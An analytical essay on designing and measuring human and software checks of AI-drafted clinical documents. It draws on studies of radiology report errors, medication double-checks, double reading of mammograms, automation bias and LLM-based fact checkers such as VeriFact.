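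*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors that remained after senior radiologists had reviewed their junior colleagues' drafts. Two other senior radiologists reread the text of 95,582 such reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, and found at least one error in 4,431 of them (4.6%). The errors included fractures recorded on the wrong side of the body and measurements given in centimetres that should have been in millimetres. The true rate must be higher, because the two could not see the scans and could find only errors visible in the text.

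Nobody recorded how many errors the drafts contained before the senior review, so the study can't show how many that review removed. But it does show how well another reader finds the errors that survive. The researchers asked three radiologists to find the 335 errors in 300 of the flawed reports.

| Reader's experience | Errors found | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67% | 56 seconds |
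| 6 years | 53% | 61 seconds |
| 3 years | 45% | 68 seconds |

An error counted only if the reader also categorised it correctly, so the readers may have noticed more errors than were counted. Even so, they found about half of the errors that two colleagues had missed, compared with the 29% that the doctors removed in Zhou's study. Unlike those doctors, they were reading only to find errors, and every report they read contained at least one.

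Ordinary reports contain far fewer errors. At Kunming's overall rate, 1,000 reports would contain about 49 errors that a reader could spot from the text. If a radiologist spent a minute on each report and found 55% of these errors, she would catch about 27 in 17 hours, or one every 37 minutes. The study didn't grade the errors by severity, so some of the 27 would presumably be harmless typing mistakes.

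Readers do better with errors that nobody has looked for yet. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes an experiment in Cologne in which researchers planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports. Two senior radiologists found an average of 89.3% of the errors, four less experienced doctors averaged 80.0%, and the best reader found 94.7%. The hospitals, languages and scoring rules all differed from those in Kunming, so the errors themselves may explain only part of the gap. But errors that survive a review are probably harder to find than a fresh set, and a hospital should not expect a second reader to catch as large a share of them as she would in unchecked drafts.

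### Removing a reader, or adding software

*The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) provides a rough test, from a South African hospital, of what happens when one person handles a report instead of two. It compared 300 reports that radiologists dictated to software and edited themselves with 300 that a transcriptionist typed and a radiologist then checked. Errors appeared in 77 of the software reports and 28 of the transcribed ones, and clinically significant errors appeared in 29 and 7. When the researchers repeated the count for the software four years later, 24.3% of reports had errors, barely different from before, so practice had not solved the problem.

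This is weaker evidence for a second check than it first appears. The transcriptionist wrote the draft, so only the radiologist checked it in both groups. The difference may reflect a person typing more accurately than the software of 2010, rather than the value of another reader. Radiologists also chose which method to use, and a single observer counted the errors from the text alone.

Software can also do the extra check. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at a hospital in Wuhan that checks each report when a radiologist submits it and shows a warning if it finds a likely error. The radiologist then decides what to do. In the year before the hospital introduced the program, 4.19% of finished reports contained an error of the kinds it checks for, such as misspellings, wrong sides and wrong units. In the following 16 months, 0.85% did.

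That is a much larger effect than Zhou's doctors achieved, but the study had no comparison group, and most of the errors were spelling mistakes. With more than 1.4 million reports, the researchers probably relied on the program to identify the errors. If so, both figures leave out any errors it can't detect. When radiologists annotated 1,000 of the earlier reports by hand, they found 506 errors. That is far more than a rate of 4.19% would suggest, unless the sample had unusually many errors or the radiologists counted differently.

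A second reader may also improve the first one's work. At the University of Chicago, radiologists began reviewing each other's reports for speech recognition errors and discussing the results at regular meetings. Patel, one of those involved, says in Diagnostic Imaging's *peer review impacts voice recognition errors* that this helped lower the error rate by motivating radiologists to proofread more carefully. If she is right, part of the benefit came from radiologists catching more of their own errors before the second review. Her account does not separate this effect from other changes at the time.

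### Second readers of the scans themselves

Many more studies have had a second radiologist reread the scan, which tests medical judgement. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 of them. The two readers disagreed in 0.4% to 22% of cases, depending on the setting. Disagreement was generally more common when the second reader specialised in that part of the body, which suggests that a second reader adds more if she knows something the first doesn't.

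Adding a second reader also increased false positives in several of the studies. In one study of scans for bowel cancer, a single reading found 11 cancers and a double reading found 12, but false positives rose from 5 to 10. In another, of breast scans, double reading raised the share of cancers detected from 80% to 91% but lowered the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 88% to 81%.

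A second checker of an AI draft may likewise "correct" a statement that was right, particularly if she relies on her own expectations instead of opening the source. A value in a UR summary is easier to verify than a shadow on a scan, because the chart usually contains the right number. But a confident second reader without the recording could do harm by "correcting" an unusual but genuine symptom that only the treating doctor heard. None of the studies of text errors described here reports how many correct statements second readers changed to incorrect ones.

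Whether the two people work separately or together can also matter. In a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, a single reader detected 33% of cancers. Two readers working separately detected 46% between them, while two who read the X-rays together and agreed on an answer detected 37%. Only separate reading increased false positives.

### A nurse followed by a physician

No study found so far has tested a nurse's check followed by a physician's check on any kind of AI draft, including clinical notes, UR summaries and CDI queries. Hospitals that rely on this sequence are extrapolating from studies of transcriptionists, residents and radiologists.

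Zhou's study is the closest in form, since a non-doctor checked first and a doctor second. It fits CDI queries better than UR summaries. A CDI specialist checks a drafted query against the chart, as the transcriptionist checked the text against the recording. The treating doctor then answers the query largely from memory. If she behaves like the doctors in Zhou's study, she may notice a wrong drug but is unlikely to correct a wrong laboratory value or examination finding. The specialist would have to get the values and findings right, because the doctor's answer would be poor evidence that anyone had checked them.

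In UR, the second person is a physician advisor, who can find a factual error only by opening the chart. If he does, he has the same source as the nurse, and his greater medical training should help him notice a missing result or a diagnosis that doesn't fit. The radiologists in Kunming had a similar task but only the text to check, and they found between 45% and 67% of the errors that others had missed. But they were told to look for errors, whereas a physician advisor's job is to decide whether the stay was necessary.

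Someone other than the doctor can also check the text after the doctor has signed it. At the Mayo Clinic, 13 transcriptionists proofread 213,977 radiology reports that 147 radiologists had already signed, according to Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*. A hospital could have nurses compare a sample of signed AI-drafted notes with the recordings. For much of this work the nurses would need less medical knowledge than the doctor, and the recordings would be a better source than the doctor's memory.

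Researchers could test these arrangements without much difficulty by extending the design of *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a 2026 pilot randomised trial. In that trial, 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals either by themselves or by editing AI drafts, and the researchers also assessed 48 unedited AI drafts. Comparing the edited drafts with the unedited ones can show what one check changes. Having a second clinician check the edited drafts, then assessing them again, would show what another check adds.

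## Why two checks catch less than their separate rates suggest

More errors tend to get past two checkers than their separate miss rates suggest, because the second checker is usually worse at finding the errors the first missed than at finding errors in general. If a nurse and a physician each miss 40% of errors, multiplying the rates predicts that 16% of errors will get past both. That figure is right only if the physician also misses 40% of the errors the nurse missed.

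### The formula

The chance that both checkers miss an error is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the second checker's miss rate on the errors the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The same chance equals the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

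The covariance measures how far the two people tend to miss the same errors. It is zero if one person's misses don't help predict the other's, positive if both tend to miss the same kinds of error, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked this out for programmers looking for faults in software, but the same algebra applies to nurses checking charts.

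Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 AI drafts containing 500 serious errors, and each of two checkers catches 60% of errors when working alone.

| Arrangement | Serious errors left |
|---|---|
| One check of every draft | 200 |
| A second check of every draft, independent of the first | 80 |
| A second check of every draft that catches 30% of what the first missed | 140 |
| A second check of a random fifth of drafts that catches 60% of what the first missed | 176 |

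When 140 errors remain, both people have missed 28% of the original 500. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 16%, so the covariance is 0.12. The second checker's 30% catch rate is only an illustration, although it is close to the 29% of remaining errors that doctors removed in Zhou's study of dictated notes. With the random fifth, the second checker sees only about 40 of the 200 remaining errors, so about 160 would be left even if she caught every error she saw.

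Engineers who estimate the risk of human error at nuclear plants allow for dependence in advance. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a method with five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next person's, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the method puts the second person's miss rate halfway between its usual value and 100%. Someone who usually misses 40% of errors would then miss 70%, as in the example where 140 errors remain.

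### Errors that get past both people

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if both are careful and neither knows about the other. Suppose half of the 500 errors are easy and each checker catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each checker still catches 60% overall. The first leaves 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones. The second is just as good, but most of the remaining errors are hard, so she catches only 75 of the 200 and leaves 125.

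Littlewood and colleagues prove that two checks catch fewer errors than their separate rates suggest whenever people apply the same method twice and some errors are harder to find than others. The second check catches as many errors as it would if the checks were independent only if every error is equally hard to find, which is never true of a medical record.

Checkers can't find some errors from the source they use, like the false oxygen level of 88% that the doctor had already signed into her note. Suppose 150 of the 500 errors are in the note itself and both checkers compare the draft with that note. To catch 60% overall, each must find 300 of the other 350. If they do so independently, together they miss about 7 of those 350, plus all 150 errors in the note, which a third and fourth reader using the same note would also miss.

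The draft can also mislead both readers in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. A senior reader who sees the same wrong suggestion as a junior one will therefore probably make some of the same mistakes.

Using two different methods helps with all of these problems. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. They analysed results from 27 students who looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 who ran tests. In one program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 81% of the code readers but only 28% of the testers missed another.

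From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults pairs would miss. Two code readers would miss 24.4% and two testers, the weaker group, 30.6%. One of each would miss only 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. No pairs actually worked together, and the advantage over independence came from only one of the two programs.

A second nurse who compares the summary with the same note is like a second code reader. Someone who plays the recording or looks up the original oxygen measurements is more like a tester, and may catch more of the errors the first nurse missed even if they catch fewer errors overall.

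### Relying on the other person

Checkers who know about each other may also try less hard. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed human checks at a British nuclear operator and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff believed that somebody else would spot any errors, and people checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. Watson and Sides also warn against passing information from the first person to the second before the second check, because it tells the second person what to expect. A physician advisor reviewing a nurse's work is less likely to defer to rank than a CDI specialist who doubts a note signed by a senior doctor.

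This kind of reliance can lower each person's catch rate, on easy errors as well as hard ones. If a hospital measures two people working alone and puts those rates into the formula, it will overestimate how much they catch together, even if it gets the covariance right.

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people catch a machine's mistakes better than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. 48 students flew simulated flights alone and 96 flew in crews of two, while a program announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told all the students that the gauges and map were always right but the program was sometimes wrong. The program failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked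 through multiplication problems.

On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either. Neither telling people that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error helped with only one kind. They obeyed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

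Each crew gave one joint response, so the crews were more like two people reviewing a draft together than two people checking it separately. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and nobody measured how closely they watched the gauges. They may have relied on the pilot or been busy.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort directly. In a simulated chemical plant, 36 people did three tasks at once, including checking an automated controller against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for this check, while others believed that the person at the next workstation shared it and that only the pair's result would count.

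People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the controller's 144 decisions. People working with a partner each checked an average of 85, and the two partners together covered 125. This was not significantly more than one person covered alone, although a study this small could easily miss a real gain.

The pairs lost coverage because each partner checked fewer decisions than people working alone did. Two people who each checked as many as the solo group would have covered about 137 between them. The partners didn't skip the same decisions more often than chance would predict, since two people who each check 85 at random would cover about 119, slightly fewer than these pairs did.

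*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two more experiments of this kind. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and pairs again did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that people reduced their effort less when they knew researchers were tracking them individually.

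A 25% drop in the first checker's catch rate could cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the first checker catches 45% of the 500 errors in the 10,000 drafts instead of 60%, because she knows a colleague will look later. That leaves 275 errors. If the colleague catches 30% of those, about 193 remain, only slightly fewer than the 200 the first checker would have left if she had known she was the only one checking.

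People don't always slacken, however. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E among visual noise and decoy Fs, this time as their only task. In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a supposed team, and second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks. Being in a team did not reduce effort.

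People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Two independent people at that rate would find about 64%. (The paper gives 64.9%, but its figures work out to 63.7%.) When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the pairs had found 70.9%. This was higher than expected because the members of the pairs had individually found slightly more than the solo group, possibly by chance.

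In the second experiment, Cymek showed second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted to be highly reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Cymek then removed the marks from the last 80 images, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors found 34% of the targets in those images and people working alone found 36%, so seeing a colleague's work had not made the second inspectors much worse.

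Cymek also describes an earlier study that is closer to checking an AI draft, in which people looked for errors in a document someone else had already reviewed. The second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A second checker may therefore check least carefully when the first one is good, which is also when the remaining errors are likely to be hardest to find.

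### Nurses who double-check medicines

Hospitals have used a different two-person check for decades. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, particularly on children's wards.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. For 92.5% of the doses, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

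Double-checking made no clear difference where the hospital required it. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and did so for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked, and the errors were potentially less serious.

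Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to do, perhaps because something about the dose worried them. Or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be careful people who make fewer errors anyway. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also provides almost no evidence on independent double-checks, because the observers saw so few.

Simulations suggest how an error gets past two nurses. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were made before the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they presumably didn't discuss that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, the median participant carried out one of the seven parts of the double-check. The most common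 part was checking the dose, which 48% did.

The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of varying quality, only three of them randomised. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most studies comparing the two did not establish whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, notes that hospital records can show that two nurses completed a check but not that the second nurse judged independently. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the common obstacles to double-checking.

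UR and CDI departments have the same obstacles, and their second reader normally receives the draft after the first has approved it. Two names on a summary are therefore weak evidence that it was checked twice. The second reader also has to search a long chart to find the evidence the first reader used, whereas in a medicine check the prescription, the drug and the patient are all at hand.

### Two readers of the same mammogram

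The best evidence for a second reader comes from breast screening. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two readers examined each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's conclusions. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had passed, and 530 of them did not have cancer.

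This came to one extra cancer for roughly every 1,200 second readings. That may well be worth it for cancer, although the extra finds are not all equally valuable. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an English study in which the cancers found only by the second reader were smaller and less aggressive. Some of those women benefited from early treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

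Breast screening avoids several of the problems in the medication studies. Both readers look at the original images, so neither depends on a colleague's description. Each records a separate conclusion, and reading the images is the whole job. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that readers who can't see their colleague's decision recall more women and detect more cancers than those who can. It also describes the European standard, in which a third reader settles disagreements. One reader is the norm in the United States.

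Even so, the 82 extra cancers don't show that the two readers' errors were independent. Hiding the first reader's decision keeps it from influencing the second reader, but a faint tumour is still hard for both to see. To measure the covariance, the researchers would also need to know how many cancers both readers missed.

A physician advisor usually works under quite different conditions, because he knows the nurse has referred the case and may read her summary before the chart.

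### A second check or a better first one

The 10,000-draft example also shows how much checking time each arrangement takes. The table assumes that every check takes ten minutes. Its last row assumes that a fifth of the drafts contain half of the remaining errors, and that the hospital can identify those drafts.

| Check | Hours of work | Errors removed | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of every draft | 1,667 | 300 | 5.6 |
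| Independent second check of every draft | 1,667 | 120 | 13.9 |
| Second check of every draft, catching 30% | 1,667 | 60 | 27.8 |
| Second check of a random fifth, catching 60% | 333 | 24 | 13.9 |
| Second check of the riskiest fifth, catching 60% | 333 | 60 | 5.6 |

A second check that catches 30% of the errors the first one missed takes as long as the first and removes a fifth as many errors. Raising the first checker's catch rate from 60% to 72% would have the same result. The hospital could use the second check's 1,667 hours to give the first checker twenty minutes per draft instead of ten, but how much that would help is unknown.

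If the first checker is approving summaries without opening the chart, or is too rushed to look for omissions, the hospital should fix that before it hires anyone else. A second checker with the same workload will probably take the same shortcuts.

Software can also strengthen a single check. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 trial in which one mammogram reader with detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers without it found 7.06. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. The trial is weak evidence about current tools because its software is old, but it shows that one reader with software can sometimes match two without it.

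A second check makes more sense when the first is already thorough and a remaining error would be expensive or dangerous. A sepsis diagnosis that moves a stay into a higher-paying group could justify a half-hour second check, unlike a misspelling. The case is stronger if the second person has something the first lacked, such as the recording or specialist knowledge, and forms her own view before seeing the first person's.

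Checking only the riskiest fifth seems to catch the most errors per hour, but this depends on choosing the right cases. The cases that nurses refer to the physician advisor are a poor choice, since few of them are likely to contain errors that make a patient look sicker. A hospital would do better to choose drafts in which one unconfirmed fact decides the level of care or the payment. If its choice were no better than random, finding each error would take 13.9 hours instead of 5.6, which is still half the time it takes when a second person repeats every check and catches 30%.

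## Designing the checks and measuring whether they work

The number of errors a hospital catches per hour of checking depends on how it designs the checks. The most important choice is what each checker compares the draft with, because even a careful checker can't find an error that appears in both the draft and the source.

### The source each checker sees

To check an AI draft, UR nurses and CDI specialists need the original entries in the chart, not only the notes that quote them. For a clinical note, the source is the conversation with the patient, so the hospital has to choose whether to check the draft against the doctor's memory or the recording.

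A doctor's memory is free to use and includes things a microphone misses, such as the look of a rash. But memory fades, and doctors who leave their notes to a scribe may remember less about their patients. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

A recording doesn't fade, but playing back a 20-minute visit takes about 20 minutes, and the hospital has to store the file securely. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets organisations delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's accuracy. A hospital that deletes everything at sign-off can't audit its notes against what people said. It could instead keep all recordings for a few weeks, draw a random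 sample for audit and delete the rest. It would also have to tell patients, because in NHS England's suggested wording, clinicians promise that the recording will be deleted as soon as they have checked the notes.

Where a fact has a second source, the second checker should use it if the hospital can afford the time.

### The facts that always get checked

Few departments have time to check every statement in an AI draft. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan et al., 2025), 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays with the patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, one person would need about 73 minutes to check a summary with 30 statements. A nurse with working links to the chart should be faster, but probably not fast enough to check everything.

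The alternative is a short list of facts that someone checks every time. For a UR summary, it might include the measurements that meet the criteria (with times and units), current drugs and how the patient receives them, allergies, the main diagnosis, and any "no" or "not" in front of an important finding. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, has collected errors of this kind. One AI tool turned "null demyelination" on a scan, meaning no sign of a serious nerve condition, into a statement that the patient had the condition. Others confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions.

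A list taken from the draft can't reveal omissions, so the nurse also needs to list what is new in the chart and look for each item in the draft.

The main objection to a fixed list is that people stop checking when they reach the end of it. If both checkers use the same list, both will miss any error it doesn't cover. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the second checker no list and by occasionally auditing whole drafts to find what the list is missing.

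### Who checks which facts

| Facts | Checker | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient said and what the examination showed | Treating physician, the same day | Memory, and the recording where in doubt |
| Measurements, results, drugs and dates | UR nurse or CDI specialist | Original entries in the chart |
| Whether the findings support a diagnosis | Treating physician, in answer to a query | Findings for and against, side by side |
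| Whether the findings justify the stay | Physician advisor | The chart, then the nurse's summary |
| Whether the record supports each code, and whether documents conflict | Coder | The whole record, after discharge |

Dividing the work this way uses each person's strengths, and having a nurse look up a creatinine result costs less per hour than having a doctor do it.

But when a hospital divides the facts among the people who sign, most facts get only one check, no matter how many people sign. Only the treating physician can correct some facts, such as the home oxygen in the earlier pneumonia case. For these, helping her would work better than adding another reader. The hospital could, for example, use the signing screen to list the patient-reported facts most likely to affect treatment or payment and ask her to confirm each one.

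### Whether the second checker works blind

In a blind second check, two people each correct the AI's original draft without seeing the other's corrections, and a third person compares the two versions. This keeps the first checker from influencing the second and produces the data for one of the estimates below. It also wastes effort, because both checkers correct the same obvious errors and someone has to settle their disagreements.

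A physician advisor cannot be fully blinded, because the referral itself shows that the nurse had doubts. Before reading her summary, he can still open the chart and write down the facts that decide the case.

For everyday work, a hospital might reasonably let the second person see the corrected draft and reserve blind checks for a sample. It should then score each checker separately, because in the monitoring experiments described earlier, people who expected feedback on their own performance put in about as much effort as people working alone.

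### Which drafts get two checks

Besides drafts that depend on one unconfirmed fact, interpreted and translated visits are good candidates for a second check. NHS England advises that someone who understands the language may need to confirm a scribe's translation. A hospital could also add second checks for a few weeks after each software update, when nobody knows yet what errors the new version makes.

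Each of these triggers is a guess about where the errors are, and staff may check drafts less carefully when they don't meet any of them. The hospital can test the triggers by also sending some randomly chosen drafts to the second checker. If the second checker finds as many serious errors per hour in the random drafts as in those the triggers selected, the triggers are not helping.

### What a week of checking costs

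Suppose a hospital sends insurers 200 AI-drafted UR summaries a week. A nurse checks eight facts in each, at 2.4 minutes per fact, and spends ten minutes looking for omissions, so each first check takes about half an hour. A second nurse rechecks the three deciding facts in 30 of the drafts and spends eight minutes looking for omissions. Someone audits every statement in six random summaries each week, or about 300 summaries a year. Twice a year, the nurses check 40 test copies containing planted errors.

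| Work | Drafts a week | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Second check of selected drafts | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Random audit | 6 | 73 | 7.3 |
| Test copies | 1.6 on average | 30 | 0.8 |

The total is about 116 hours, or roughly three full-time nurses' work, not counting the time to prepare the test copies. The second check and the measurement add only 16% to the hours spent on the first check, whereas a full second check of every draft would double them.

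The first check takes the most time, and a hospital will be tempted to shorten it. Allowing ten minutes per draft would cut it to 33 hours a week, but at this pace that is only enough time to check about four facts, with none left to search for omissions. Xsolis claims that its drafting tool saves about five minutes per review. Across 200 reviews, that would save nearly 17 hours, just enough for the selective second check and the measurement.

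### Software that looks for missing facts

Software is a much faster second checker than a physician. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a model rated each summary of a patient's record in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes. The model's ratings agreed closely with the physicians' ratings. But rating a summary's overall quality is easier than finding a single wrong dose in it.

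In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI judges find individual errors. A judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The team made flawed copies of clean notes, removing one fact from each of 293 and adding or altering one in each of 202. They compared eight judge designs, which differed in what the model had to look for, how it answered and how many times it ran.

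When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below its error-free version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice, a hospital has a single note and no error-free version to compare it with. The two designs that flagged notes most often flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the error-free notes.

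The likely reason is that a false statement gives the model something to look up in the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to look up. Fox and colleagues tried five remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on finding omissions |
|---|---|
| Tell the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy | More flags on flawed and perfect notes alike |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | Fewer flags on both |
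| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Little change |
| Add an explicit instruction to report omissions | Flags on flawed notes rose from 13% to 26%, but 12% of perfect notes still drew one |
| Let software rewrite the instructions | Gains on a small test set vanished on new consultations |

The model did better when the researchers had it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. They did this in two ways. The first used three separate steps, in which the model listed the facts without seeing the note, graded their importance, and then looked for each one. This version flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. The second put the listing and checking into a single prompt and gave the model more room to reason.

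| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on the most serious omissions, catching 40% and 59% of them. They nearly always failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the separate steps caught none.

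Suppose 30 of a hospital's 200 notes have an omission, close to the rate in the team's scribe audit. The single prompt would flag about 11 of those 30 notes and about 11 of the 170 without an omission. The separate steps would flag about seven of the 30 and five of the 170. The single prompt costs under five cents a note, roughly a tenth as much as the separate steps, but its flag is only a low score, so someone has to reread the whole note. The separate steps identify the missing fact, which a nurse can check in moments.

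A hospital shouldn't expect exactly these rates. When the team ran the single prompt on real scribe notes, 44% of the notes with no verified error scored below the cut-off that had worked on the test notes, so each hospital would have to reset the cut-off using its own notes. Ordinary judges may also do better than their results in the table, because the team allowed them almost no reasoning. More reasoning or a different model improved some of them, but they remained much better at finding additions and alterations than omissions.

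The result suggests that a list of facts from the chart could help nurses too, by giving them something definite to look for. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list raises a nurse's catch rate.

### Software that holds the patient's record

VeriFact, the program from Chung's team at Stanford, is closer to what a UR department needs because it compares a draft with the chart instead of a transcript. It splits the draft into statements and retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the patient's record for each one. It then uses a language model to classify each statement as "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" by those facts, and to give a reason.

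HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%. An earlier version of the paper gave 92.7% for VeriFact.

The comparison slightly favours VeriFact, because the 88.5% measures how often individual clinicians agreed with one another, while VeriFact's figure measures agreement with the clinicians' combined verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. In the earlier version, the clinicians' figure also came from a test on short claims and VeriFact's from a test on whole sentences. On short claims, VeriFact scored 88.8% and the clinicians 88.5%, practically a tie. On whole sentences, VeriFact led by 92.7% to 84.7%.

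High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a checker finds errors, because most statements in a draft are true. In one example summary in Chung and colleagues' paper, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 statements as supported. A program that always answered "supported" would have agreed with VeriFact on 90% of them without finding any errors. The clinicians agreed with each other far less often about doubtful statements. Where at least one had marked a statement from an AI-written summary "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%.

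VeriFact also treats the record as true and checks only what the draft contains. It would pass the false oxygen level of 88% in the earlier example, because the signed note says 88%, and it can't detect that a draft leaves out a doubled creatinine. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which documents the test data, reports that all 100 patients came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and that many of their ward and clinic notes were missing.

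The two studies are therefore consistent. Software can already do much of the work of tracing statements to the chart, but finding omissions requires a separate list of facts and still fails more often than it succeeds. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a compromise in which clinicians choose the key facts for each patient and a panel of AI models votes on whether a summary includes them. This gives the software a good list, but clinicians have to spend time writing it.

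### Where the software fits

It is safer for the nurse to check the draft before she sees the software's flags, because if she sees them first, she may check only those. Checking first makes the two checks more independent and lets the hospital count what the software finds after she has finished, though she has to go back to the draft once she sees the flags.

However, there is a case for running a record checker on the raw draft. VeriFact's judgements agreed less with clinicians' judgements on human-written summaries, partly because people include things they know from outside the record. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a clinician edits an AI draft. The software can run on the raw draft and hold back its flags until the nurse has finished.

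She should also have to answer each flag, because in Bedi's study highlighting alone didn't make the finished summaries more complete.

The hospital should also ask which model the checker uses. In the VeriFact experiment, the same model wrote and judged the summaries. A model that misreads an abbreviation when it writes may misread it again when it checks. Using a different model for the check is an inexpensive precaution, though it won't remove every shared mistake.

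### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The most direct way to measure a check is to hide known errors in copies of real drafts. Someone first checks the drafts thoroughly, then puts one error in each copy: a wrong number, an added or missing "not", a wrong drug or an omission, in roughly the mix that audits find. The copies go into the nurses' normal worklist with a hidden marker that stops them from reaching the record or the insurer. Staff should know that tests happen but not which drafts they are. Some copies without errors should also be included, to show how often a checker "corrects" something that was right.

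Suppose the nurses catch 26 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 65%. Another 40 errors might give a different result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 50% to 78%. If they catch 30 of 40 six months later, the interval is 60% to 86%, and the hospital can't tell whether they have improved. If they had caught 104 of 160, the rate would still be 65%, but the interval would narrow to 57% to 72%.

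Measuring how well a second nurse catches the errors the first one missed takes many more planted errors. The first nurse missed 14 of the 40. If the second nurse catches four of those 14, her catch rate is 29%, but the confidence interval runs from 12% to 55%. To collect 100 missed errors, the hospital would have to plant nearly 290.

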